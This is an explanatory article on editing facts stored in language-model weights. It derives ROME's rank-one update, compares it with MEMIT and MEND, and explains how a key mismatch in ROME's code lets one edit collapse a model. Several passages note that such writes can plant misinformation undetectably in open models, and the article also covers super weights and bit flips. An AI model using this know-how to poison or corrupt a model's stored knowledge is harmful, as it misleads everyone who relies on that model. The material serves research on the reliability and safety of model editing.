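# Unsafe writes to model parameters: how a single edit can corrupt or poison a language model's stored knowledge

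## How a fact is written into a model's weights

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing some of the numbers inside a trained language model to change what it answers about one particular fact. A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on a very large collection of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets and which normally stay fixed while people use the model. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that editing researchers still use, has 1.5 billion weights.

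Any change to a model's weights after training is a write. An edit is a write meant to change one stated fact and leave everything else as it was. In the notation of *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), an editing method constructs an update Δθ that changes the model's parameters from θ to θ + Δθ. A model uses the same weights for many facts and for grammar, so a write can alter answers that nobody meant to touch. In bad cases it destroys the model's general ability, which researchers call collapse. Someone can also use editing to plant a falsehood on purpose. Most of the published experiments use open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small and mostly old by 2026 standards.

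### The feed-forward block as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds two contributions to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one token's vector at a time. The block multiplies the vector x by a matrix W_in, applies a non-linear function f that suppresses negative numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W, so its output is W f(W_in x).

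In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argue that feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, act as memories made of key-value pairs. Each neuron has a key in the block's first matrix, which responds to some pattern in the text, and a value in the second, which the block adds to its output in proportion to that response. The researchers picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to phrases ending in a time range, and another to television shows.

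The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a value promoted most matched the next word of its key's strongest trigger in up to about 3.5% of cases. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real. In at least about 68% of the examples, the block's top prediction differed from that of any of its values. Because the output blends these values, an editor is unlikely to find a single neuron for Berlin and overwrite it.

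Many editing methods therefore use a coarser view, in which the key is a vector for the whole layer rather than for a single neuron. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) compares the two views. In the per-neuron view, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes as one interpretation of the block, a layer has as many keys as neurons. In the per-layer view, the whole intermediate vector f(W_in x) is the key, and the second matrix W maps it to a value. A layer then has infinitely many possible keys, and changing a fact means changing the value that W assigns to one of them.

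In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built on the per-layer view to develop ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They chose which layer to edit using causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowers the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The third keeps the noise but restores some internal vectors to their values from the first run, to measure how much of that probability returns. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at that token. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks look up a subject's properties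 as soon as the model has processed its name.

Later work has cast doubt on how precisely this tracing locates a fact. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three wordings of the prompt and got layers 16, 12 and 20. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already reported "surprising differences" between localizing facts and editing them. In practice people often skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, used the default layer of its software. Such edits still work, which suggests that a layer can accept a new fact without having stored the old one, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model kept the fact before.

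### From a fact to an update matrix

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, capital, Berlin). An edit replaces the object. For example, Benz and colleagues changed Berlin to Paris in GPT-2 XL without visible harm to the model. For this edit, ROME needs a key k that represents Germany inside the chosen layer and a value v* that will make the model answer Paris. It then has to make the layer return v* for k.

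The key comes first. The word "Germany" produces a slightly different vector in every context, because attention mixes in the words before it. ROME therefore puts short random texts x₁, …, x_N in front of the subject s, reads off the intermediate vector at the subject's last token each time, and takes the average:

k = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

The model generates the random texts used as prefixes. The ROME paper gives their number as 50 in the main text and 20 in the appendix. Averaging over them helps modestly. Without prefixes, the method's overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

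Finding the value is a matter of search, and no weight changes while it goes on. ROME overrides the block's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z and adjusts z by gradient descent to make this quantity small:

(1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

Here P_z is the model with z substituted, and P is the original model. The first term shrinks as P_z assigns a higher probability to the new object o* after the prompt p, "The capital of Germany is". The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the two models' predictions for the prompt p′, "Germany is a", so that changing the capital doesn't also change the model's knowledge that Germany is a country. The search stops after at most 20 steps, and the final z is v*.

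What remains is to find a new matrix Ŵ with Ŵk = v*. Infinitely many matrices satisfy that equation, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the rest of the memory. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values, and assume that W is the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V. Such a fit obeys the normal equation

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

Now minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v*. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, the minimum lies where

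ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, Ŵ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting this back into the constraint gives Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = v*, which fixes Λ, and the update matrix is

Δ = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The column vector v* − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which inputs the change affects. C records the directions that existing keys use heavily, and its inverse steers the update away from them. The denominator scales the update so that the edited layer returns exactly v* for k. If the denominator is close to zero, Δ becomes very large, which is one way a single edit can cause the model to collapse.

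A matrix that is the product of one column and one row has rank one, which gives the method its name. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. An edit can change all of its roughly ten million entries, but two vectors with a total of 8,000 numbers describe the whole change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to look for edited layers.

The derivation idealizes training, which does not literally solve a least-squares problem for W. Nobody has the list of keys and values that K and V stand for, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 intermediate vectors that the model produces while reading Wikipedia. Multiplying C by a constant does not change the update, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator of the formula. The relative sizes of its entries do matter, and the update disturbs little only for the kinds of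 text that went into the estimate.

### The update in two dimensions

Take a layer whose vectors have only two entries, and let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is k = (1,0) and the editor wants the value v* = (0,2). Then Wk = (1,0), the gap v* − Wk is (−1,2), C⁻¹k is (1,0), and the denominator is 1. Multiplying the column (−1,2) by the row (1,0) gives

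Δ = [ −1  0 ; 2  0 ], with rows (−1,0) and (2,0),

and adding it to W gives

Ŵ = [ 0  0 ; 2  1 ], with rows (0,0) and (2,1).

The edited matrix returns (0,2) for k, as intended, and still returns (0,1) for the key (0,1), which is at a right angle to k. But the edit also changes the output for keys that point partly in the direction of k. For example, the matrix used to return (1,1) for the key (1,1) and now returns (0,3).

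C affects the edit once the layer already stores keys. Suppose it stores (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so that C has rows (2,1) and (1,2). The same edit now gives a Δ with rows (−1, 0.5) and (2, −1). The output for k is still (0,2). The output for (1,1) shifts half as much as before, while the output for (0,1), which did not change before, now shifts a little. The sum of the squared shifts over the three stored keys drops from 10 to 7.5. ROME minimises this sum, but an individual fact can still have a noticeable error when the sum is small.

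In a real model, an edited fact can also look different from a learned one. Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL and tracked the top candidate words at each layer. Before the edit, words connected with South Africa entered the top ten only at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top candidate from layer 24 onwards. In this single case, the edit looks more like an override inserted at an earlier layer than a correction of the stored fact.

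### How to tell whether an edit worked

Researchers usually evaluate an edit with four measures, though their names vary. Efficacy measures whether the edit works on its own prompt. After an edit that makes Paris the capital of Germany, for example, the model should complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris". Generalization measures whether the edit also works on paraphrases, such as "Germany's capital city is". Locality measures whether unrelated facts survived, so that the capital of Poland is still Warsaw. Portability measures whether the model correctly answers questions that depend on the new fact. If Paris is the capital of Germany, the river that flows through the German capital should be the Seine.

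In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) call the first two "reliability" and "generality". Meng and colleagues call locality "specificity", while Benz and colleagues use "locality" to mean that an edit changes only a few parameters.

The strictness of these tests depends on the scoring. The CounterFact dataset, which Meng and colleagues built from 21,919 false statements, counts an edit as effective if the new object has become more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than either. Another common dataset, zsRE, requires the new object to be the model's top answer, but it tests locality with a randomly chosen unrelated fact, a method that Meng and colleagues found barely detects damage. CounterFact instead tests neighbours that share the old object. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, CounterFact tests whether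 the model still places the Louvre in Paris.

Portability is the hardest of the four to define. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model's output included Loch Lomond among the island's surroundings, though the edit had not mentioned it. But their edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

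All four measures test facts, and a model can pass them even when its ordinary prose has become incoherent. Perplexity helps detect this by measuring how well the model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log P over the tokens of a text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A higher number means worse prediction, and a model that always splits its probability equally among 50 candidates, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 50. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a perplexity of 49.0 for the unedited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and at most 50.8 after any one of 1,000 ordinary ROME edits.

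### Other ways of writing a fact

The most obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the new sentence. Because a single sentence is so little data, the model tends to overfit. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) proposed constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far the weights can move from their original values. In the version that Meng and colleagues tested on GPT-2 XL, no weight could change by more than 0.0005.

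A hypernetwork is a second, smaller network that learns how to edit a language model. Mitchell and colleagues built one called MEND. It starts from the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would move the weights. For a single token, this gradient is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so MEND's small networks transform those two vectors instead of a full matrix. The result is added to the weights in one step. The networks are trained on example edits, with a reward when the edited model answers a related prompt correctly and a penalty when its output on an unrelated prompt changes. After hours or days of training, each edit takes about a tenth of a second. *PropMEND* (2025) extends the approach and aims to help the model apply a new fact to related questions.

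On 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, each made separately, Meng and colleagues found the following percentages of successful tests.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The methods have nearly the same efficacy. Plain fine-tuning reaches 100% but gets nearly nine out of ten neighbouring facts wrong. Adding the constraint preserves the neighbouring facts, but half of the paraphrased prompts then no longer produce the new fact. ROME did well on both measures, but its developers ran the comparison, in 2022.

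ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands together. For each fact it first finds the hidden state that the last of several chosen layers should produce (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It then works upwards from the lowest, and each layer supplies a share of the change still missing. Within a layer the update is

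Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₁ holds the new keys, R the gaps between wanted and current values, and C₀ plays the part of C. The new facts are no longer hard constraints. They compete with the old ones in a single least-squares problem, so the size of C₀, which cancelled out in ROME, now sets how much weight the old facts carry. With 10,000 zsRE facts in GPT-J, MEMIT reached an efficacy of 96.7%, against 21.0% for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* still takes MEMIT as its representative of methods that locate a layer and then edit it; other successors add a null-space constraint, which confines the update to directions that the old keys do not use.

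In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt without changing the weights. The user, or the software around the model, might write, for example, "The capital of Germany is now Paris. What is the capital of Germany?" The effect lasts only as long as the new fact stays in the prompt. A write to the weights persists for everyone who uses that copy of the model, and nothing in the conversation reveals it.

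### Who edits models, and why

The usual reason to edit a model is maintenance. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model trained in 2019 that still favours Theresa May as British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken over, and they describe edits as patches for models already in use. The MEMIT paper adds the examples of search systems that should keep up with breaking news and companies that want a model to know their own products. Retraining a model for these purposes is too expensive. The ROME paper instead presents its method as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge. It says the method is not meant for large-scale training and warns that direct editing could be used to add misinformation or bias to a model.

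The documented uses of weight editing are nearly all in research. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, report that ROME is widely used in studies of interpretability and of unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. Use is still largely confined to research in 2026. Benz and colleagues offer a graphical interface to EasyEdit, an actively maintained open library of editing methods, for researchers and newcomers to the field. *CounterMoral* mainly used GPT-2 XL, with a smaller trial on Llama-2-7b, and dropped MEND after encountering a probable bug in the library. Public evidence is lacking that any company keeps a commercial model current by editing its weights, and a company can put the news into the prompt instead.

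How much individuals use model editing is harder to judge, because anyone who downloads an open model can change its weights without telling anybody. The code for ROME is free, and a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one workstation graphics card.

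## When one write destroys the whole model

A single ROME edit can leave a language model unable to produce a coherent sentence. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to add to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, an edit that someone maintaining a model might well want to make. Afterwards GPT-J generated meaningless text, and its scores on three standard tests dropped close to random guessing. Gupta and colleagues call such edits "disabling edits" and give an example in which the damaged model repeats one word over and over.

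### How often a single edit caused collapse

To find out how common the problem was, the Butterfly Effect team applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured its perplexity on 50 sentences. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. Before editing, their three models had perplexities between 37 and 68. ROME edits from the CounterFact dataset collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85, and Llama2-7b (a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023) in 21. Even GPT-J collapsed on fewer than one CounterFact edit in 250. The team ran the same search with MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning, and also on zsRE, but they report single-edit collapse only for ROME on CounterFact.

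They then tested the most damaged copy of each model on three benchmarks. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, HellaSwag whether it can pick the best of four endings to a text, and PIQA whether it can pick the better of two answers to a question about everyday physics. Random guessing scores 0%, 25% and 50% respectively.

| Model | Perplexity | LAMBADA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) |
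|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before | 68 | 44.6 | 40.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, after one edit | 179,838 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 52.7 |
| GPT-J, before | 50 | 61.4 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, after one edit | 184,391 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama2-7b, before | 37 | 68.1 | 57.1 | 78.5 |
| Llama2-7b, after one edit | 7,751 | 0.1 | 26.1 | 50.9 |

The edited GPT-J has a perplexity of 184,391, whereas guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give about 50,000. The edited model does worse because it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

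Perplexity after these edits varies between runs, perhaps because ROME generates its prefixes at random. In their follow-up paper on the causes of collapse, Yang and colleagues repeated the edits and measured maximum perplexities of about 26,000 for both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In another run on GPT-2 XL, even the mildest collapse produced a perplexity of 2,178, so collapsed models are easy to distinguish from healthy ones.

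The new facts look harmless, and how false or strange they are seems to have little to do with whether an edit destroys the model. GPT-2 XL collapsed after edits that made IBM the creator of Minecraft, Beijing the capital of Scotland and Boeing the producer of the iPhone. GPT-J collapsed after an edit that put Canada in FIFA instead of NATO, and after another that put Spain in Antarctica. The edits that collapse these two models overlap heavily, and nearly all their subjects are single common words at the very start of the prompt. Llama2-7b collapses after a different set of edits, whose subjects are names that end in a period. Changing the music of Call Cobbs, Jr. from jazz to fantasy destroyed it, while changing Jon Larsen's from jazz to opera did not.

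The low rate in CounterFact also reflects the subjects in the dataset. The Butterfly Effect used GPT-3.5 to write 1,392 false statements about well-known subjects, each named by a single word at the start of the prompt, such as "Tesla's founder is Gates". It used ROME to make each edit separately in GPT-2 XL, and 469 of the edits, about a third, pushed perplexity above 1,000. People maintaining a model would most often want to update facts about countries, companies and products with one-word names, so a rate of one in 250 understates their risk.

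### Two keys in one formula

The ROME formula in the previous section uses one key k throughout, the average over the subject's appearances after random prefixes. Gupta and colleagues first looked for the fault in the optimization problem behind that formula and found nothing there that would make some updates so large. They then read the code that ROME's developers had released and discovered that it computes something else. Write k̄ for the average key with prefixes and kᵘ for the key that the subject produces in the bare prompt, with no prefix. The code calculates

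Δ = (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ).

The row vector comes from k̄, but the gap and the denominator contain kᵘ. For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the substitution makes little difference.

Δ can become enormous when its denominator is close to zero. If the same key is used throughout, the denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a squared length, with each direction weighted by C⁻¹, and it is positive for every key except zero. If two different keys are used, the denominator measures how much they overlap, which can be close to zero even for long vectors if they are nearly at right angles.

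The follow-up paper, whose team found the mismatch independently, measured this. For the facts that collapse GPT-2 XL, the denominator averages 0.04 in absolute value, compared with 9.60 for ordinary facts. The norm of the numerator, which measures that matrix's overall size, averages 168.55, compared with 79.91. So the numerator roughly doubles while the denominator shrinks by a factor of 240. Dividing the averages roughly estimates the update's size at 4,200 in the collapse cases and 8 in the ordinary ones.

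GPT-J shows the same pattern, with a denominator of 0.04 in the collapse cases and 12.78 in the others. Llama2-7b is the clearest example because its numerators are smaller in the collapse cases (4.57 against 16.52), so only the denominator (0.01 against 2.63) can account for the damage.

The mixed formula is also why an edit can destroy a model and still pass its efficacy test. Multiplying Δ by kᵘ cancels the denominator against the same product in the numerator, leaving v* − Wkᵘ. This is exactly the change needed to make the layer return v* for the bare prompt, which is the prompt efficacy tests use. Locality tests can miss the damage too. One edit in the Butterfly Effect paper changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose to 6,275 and its PIQA score fell to 54.6%, yet the edit got a perfect locality score.

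### The two-dimensional example with mismatched keys

In the earlier example, W and C were identity matrices, the key was (1,0) and the editor wanted the value (0,2). The update had rows (−1,0) and (2,0). Now let (1,0) be the prefixed key k̄, and suppose the subject alone produces kᵘ = (0.01,1), which is nearly perpendicular to k̄.

The gap is (0,2) − (0.01,1) = (−0.01,1). The denominator is the product of (1,0) and (0.01,1), which is 0.01. Multiplying the column (−0.01,1) by the row (1,0) and dividing by 0.01 gives

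Δ = [ −1  0 ; 100  0 ], with rows (−1,0) and (100,0),

so the largest entry is 100 where it used to be 2. The edited matrix is

Ŵ = [ 0  0 ; 100  1 ], with rows (0,0) and (100,1).

For kᵘ it returns (0, 100 × 0.01 + 1) = (0,2), the value the editor wanted, so the edit succeeds on its own prompt. But when the subject appears in the middle of a text, with key (1,0), the output is (0,100). The key (1,1) now gives (0,101), where the earlier edit gave (0,3). Even (0.1,1), which has only a small component in the direction of k̄, gives (0,11) instead of (0.1,1). In a real model, the later layers receive these oversized vectors for any word whose key has some component in that direction, and most of those words are unrelated to the edited fact.

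### Why the first word of a prompt is different

GPT-style models read from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself. In the prompt "France is a part of the", "France" is the first token, but it no longer is once ROME adds a prefix. The two keys then come from the same word in two positions, which the model represents very differently.

This also explains the single-word pattern. ROME takes the key from the last token of the subject, so the key for a name with several tokens never comes from the first position. A one-word subject later in the prompt, like Germany in "The capital of Germany is", is safe for the same reason.

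To check the explanation, Yang and colleagues plotted the keys of first tokens from ordinary prompts, which had not caused any collapse, and found that they were just as unusual as the keys in the collapse cases. When they put random text in front of the hard prompts, the subjects' keys moved back among the normal ones. The keys are therefore unusual because of their position at the start of the prompt, and they are unusual before anyone edits the model.

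In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits receives nearly the same key whatever word a text begins with. The keys of different first tokens lie on average 0.58 from their common centre at that layer, while the keys of later tokens lie 13.9 from theirs. This difference appears only after layer 8, and the reason for it is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's left-to-right design makes the first token differ from the rest. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other, they found that the first token looked like the others. That fits their idea, though T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways.

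They also tested the position embedding, which encodes each token's place in the input. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding cut the average perplexity of GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from 19,878 to 1,398, which still counts as a collapse, and had little effect on GPT-J. In the reverse test, they took ordinary facts whose subject is the second token and gave that token the first token's position embedding. GPT-2 XL's average perplexity rose from 69 to 39,715, while GPT-J's stayed at 49. The position embedding therefore contributes to collapse in some models but cannot be the whole cause.

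Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b keep working after the edits that ruin GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, add a special marker at the start of every input. The marker takes the first position and moves the subject to the second, where its key is normal. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, all three models collapsed on the same facts. Llama2-7b's perplexity was at least 16,280 in all of these cases. The protection comes from a formatting convention, so a model edited by a script that omits the marker would lose it.

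### Subjects that end in a period

The start marker does not help Llama2-7b with its own 21 cases, such as Bandai Co., Ltd. or Joe Garagiola Sr. The same edits do not harm other models. In Llama3-8b, for example, the highest perplexity after any of them was 44.0, compared with 41.7 before editing. The tiny denominators show that the two keys differ here as well. Because the cases are so rare, the follow-up paper leaves open why a final period would make them differ.

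Related research may help explain why a single write can destroy a model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few entries in a model's internal vectors that are far larger than the rest and appear only at certain tokens. In GPT-2, they appear only at the first token of a text. In Llama2-7b, they appear at the first word and at the first period or line break. *House of Cards* (2024) adds that when a start marker precedes the text, Llama2-7b's first word loses its massive activation, while the first period keeps its own.

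These are the positions where the models collapse. In a bare prompt that begins with "Joe Garagiola Sr.", the period at the end of the name is the first one in the text. If ROME adds a prefix that contains a period, the name's period is no longer the first. The same token could then produce two very different keys, as "France" does in GPT-2 XL when it moves away from the start of the text.

Neither paper deals with editing, so the connection is a conjecture. It also doesn't easily explain Mistral-7b, which has massive activations at punctuation marks too but is not harmed by the edits that collapse Llama2-7b. An easy, direct test would be to repeat the 21 edits with prefixes that contain no periods or line breaks and check whether the models still collapse.

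### Repairing the formula

The obvious repair is to use the same key throughout the formula. Gupta and colleagues' r-ROME and Yang and colleagues' C-ROME (Consistent-ROME) both use the prefixed key k̄, as the original derivation intended. Gupta and colleagues also tried p-ROME, which uses the bare key kᵘ. They made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits with each version and found the following percentages of successful tests.

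| Model and version | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-J, r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| GPT-J, p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, original code | 99.9 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, r-ROME | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, p-ROME | 99.7 | 88.7 | 76.3 |

The largest updates shrank by orders of magnitude. In GPT-J, the repaired formula also improved ordinary edits, with more paraphrases answered correctly and more neighbouring facts left intact. GPT-2 XL gained almost nothing on either measure and lost a little efficacy. The results for p-ROME, which omits the prefixes, show that they help an edit carry over to paraphrases. Without them, GPT-2 XL learned the new fact for the exact prompt but failed on more of the paraphrases.

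Tests of C-ROME concentrated on the edits that had collapsed each model. Using one key throughout reduced the highest perplexity after any of these edits from 26,085 to 70.7 in GPT-2 XL, barely above the unedited model's 68.8. The maximum fell from 25,909 to 51.8 in GPT-J and from 10,575 to 33.2 in Llama2-7b. The repair also works for Llama2-7b's period cases, which nobody has explained.

However, most of these edits no longer worked. C-ROME's efficacy on the hard facts was 5.2% in GPT-2 XL (4 of 77 facts), 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama2-7b. C-ROME stores the new fact under a key that the bare prompt doesn't produce, as the two-dimensional example shows. With (1,0) as the only key, the edited matrix has rows (0,0) and (2,1), as in the previous section. Given the bare subject's key (0.01,1), it returns (0,1.02). The unedited layer returned (0.01,1) and the target was (0,2), so the edit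 hardly changed the output.

Averages over a whole dataset hide this failure. The hard facts make up less than 0.4% of CounterFact, so r-ROME could fail on all of them and still score above 99% for efficacy.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to begin prompts about such a subject with one of the random prefixes used during editing. This raises efficacy on the hard facts to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91.3% in Llama2-7b. Generalization stays poor, at 16.9%, 32.9% and 29.4% respectively, though C-ROME reaches only 42% to 50% even on ordinary facts.

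The remedy also has a practical weakness. The prefix is not part of the weights, so the software around the model has to detect the affected prompts and add the prefix each time. Someone who downloads the edited weights and types "France is a part of the" usually gets the old answer.

### Later reproductions

In July 2026, Benz and colleagues reproduced the collapse in GPT-2 XL using three facts that the earlier papers had not used. An edit that put China on the continent of Antarctica raised the model's perplexity about fiftyfold. The denominator and the size of the update each differed by a factor of about a thousand from their usual values of around 10. Two comparison edits did no harm. One began with Sri Lanka, whose name takes more than one token, and the other had Germany in the middle of the prompt. When they repeated the China edit with r-ROME, all the measurements returned to normal.

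Three edits to one model from 2019 are a small sample, but the outcomes matched the explanation's predictions. The experiment also shows that a researcher who picks ROME in 2026 can still run into a problem that two groups solved in 2024. The tool used in the experiment runs on EasyEdit, which offers both ROME and r-ROME, and the plain ROME option destroyed the model.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) also reports extreme cases, with some ROME edits pushing perplexity into the hundreds and others into the tens of millions. On the paper's test text, the mean perplexity of GPT-2 XL rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after ROME edits. A few collapses can raise a mean like this, so it is a poor measure of what a typical edit does.

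### How much of the collapse was a coding error

Gupta and colleagues conclude that disabling edits are "an artifact of irregularities in the implementation of ROME" and that the method's mathematics is sound. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Separate groups removed the collapse in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b by making the keys consistent, and the algebra shows how mismatched keys produce updates of the size they measured.

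But the released code made this mistake in every edit, and more than 99% of the CounterFact edits did not cause a collapse. The mistake became destructive only in combination with a real property of the models, which represent a word at the start of a text quite differently from the same word further on. Correcting the code does not change that property. The derivation assumes that a single key can represent the subject in every context, which is false for these subjects. The original code hid this failure by forcing the right answer to the bare prompt, but doing so damaged the rest of the model. The corrected code prevents that damage, but the edit still fails.

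At least one other method has the same problem. "The Butterfly Effect" also tested KN, an older technique that finds individual "knowledge neurons" associated with a fact and changes them. When used to edit the first thousand CounterFact facts, one at a time, KN frequently collapsed all three models. KN doesn't use the ROME formula, so mismatched keys cannot be the reason. The corrected ROME also has limits once edits accumulate, as its developers acknowledge.

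The coding error explains why ROME destroyed these models, so anyone using ROME should use a corrected version. We can't conclude that a single edit with correct code is always safe, because the two papers that introduced the repair tested it on three models, the newest from 2023, and on facts from a single dataset.

### Writes to a single number

ROME can change every weight in a matrix, but in some models changing a single weight is enough to destroy performance. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead left accuracy at 69.2%. They call such a weight a super weight and found at most six in any model they examined. Super weights produce the massive activations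 described above. Without its super weight, Llama-7B gives too much probability to commas, periods and words like "the".

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing the two largest weights in each of five other models, including Gemma-2-9B, had no measurable effect, and they infer that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose those weights by size alone, and Llama-7B's super weight is not its largest weight, so they may have missed super weights in these models.

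The largest weights in OLMo-1B are only about 0.83, so zeroing two of them is a tiny write compared with a mismatched ROME edit. A small update can do as much damage as a huge one if it changes the wrong weights.

A hardware fault can also rewrite a weight. A 16-bit floating-point number has five exponent bits, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80% with one such flip in a graphics card's memory. They did not test language models, and they assumed the card's error correction was off. Error correction stopped the early attacks of this type, but *GPUThor* (2026) reports one that works on cards with error correction on.

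## How a write disturbs facts it was not aimed at

Even a correctly computed edit changes what the layer returns for keys other than the subject's. For any other key k′, the output moves by Δk′. Substituting the formula for the update matrix gives

Δk′ = α(v* − Wk), with α = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The number α measures how much k′ overlaps with the edited key k. It is 1 for k itself and 0 for a key perpendicular to the update's row vector. The disturbance grows with the overlap. In the first two-dimensional example, where the gap v* − Wk is (−1,2), the key (0.6,0.8) has an α of 0.6. Its output moves by (−0.6,1.2), from (0.6,0.8) to (0,2.0). The key (0,1) has an α of 0, so its output does not change.

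Every disturbed key receives a multiple of the same vector. An edit that changes Germany's capital from Berlin to Paris adds some of the vector that produces "Paris" to the layer's output for any overlapping key, even if that key belongs to a river or a footballer. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise traces unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal space, which may not match any connection a person would see between two facts.

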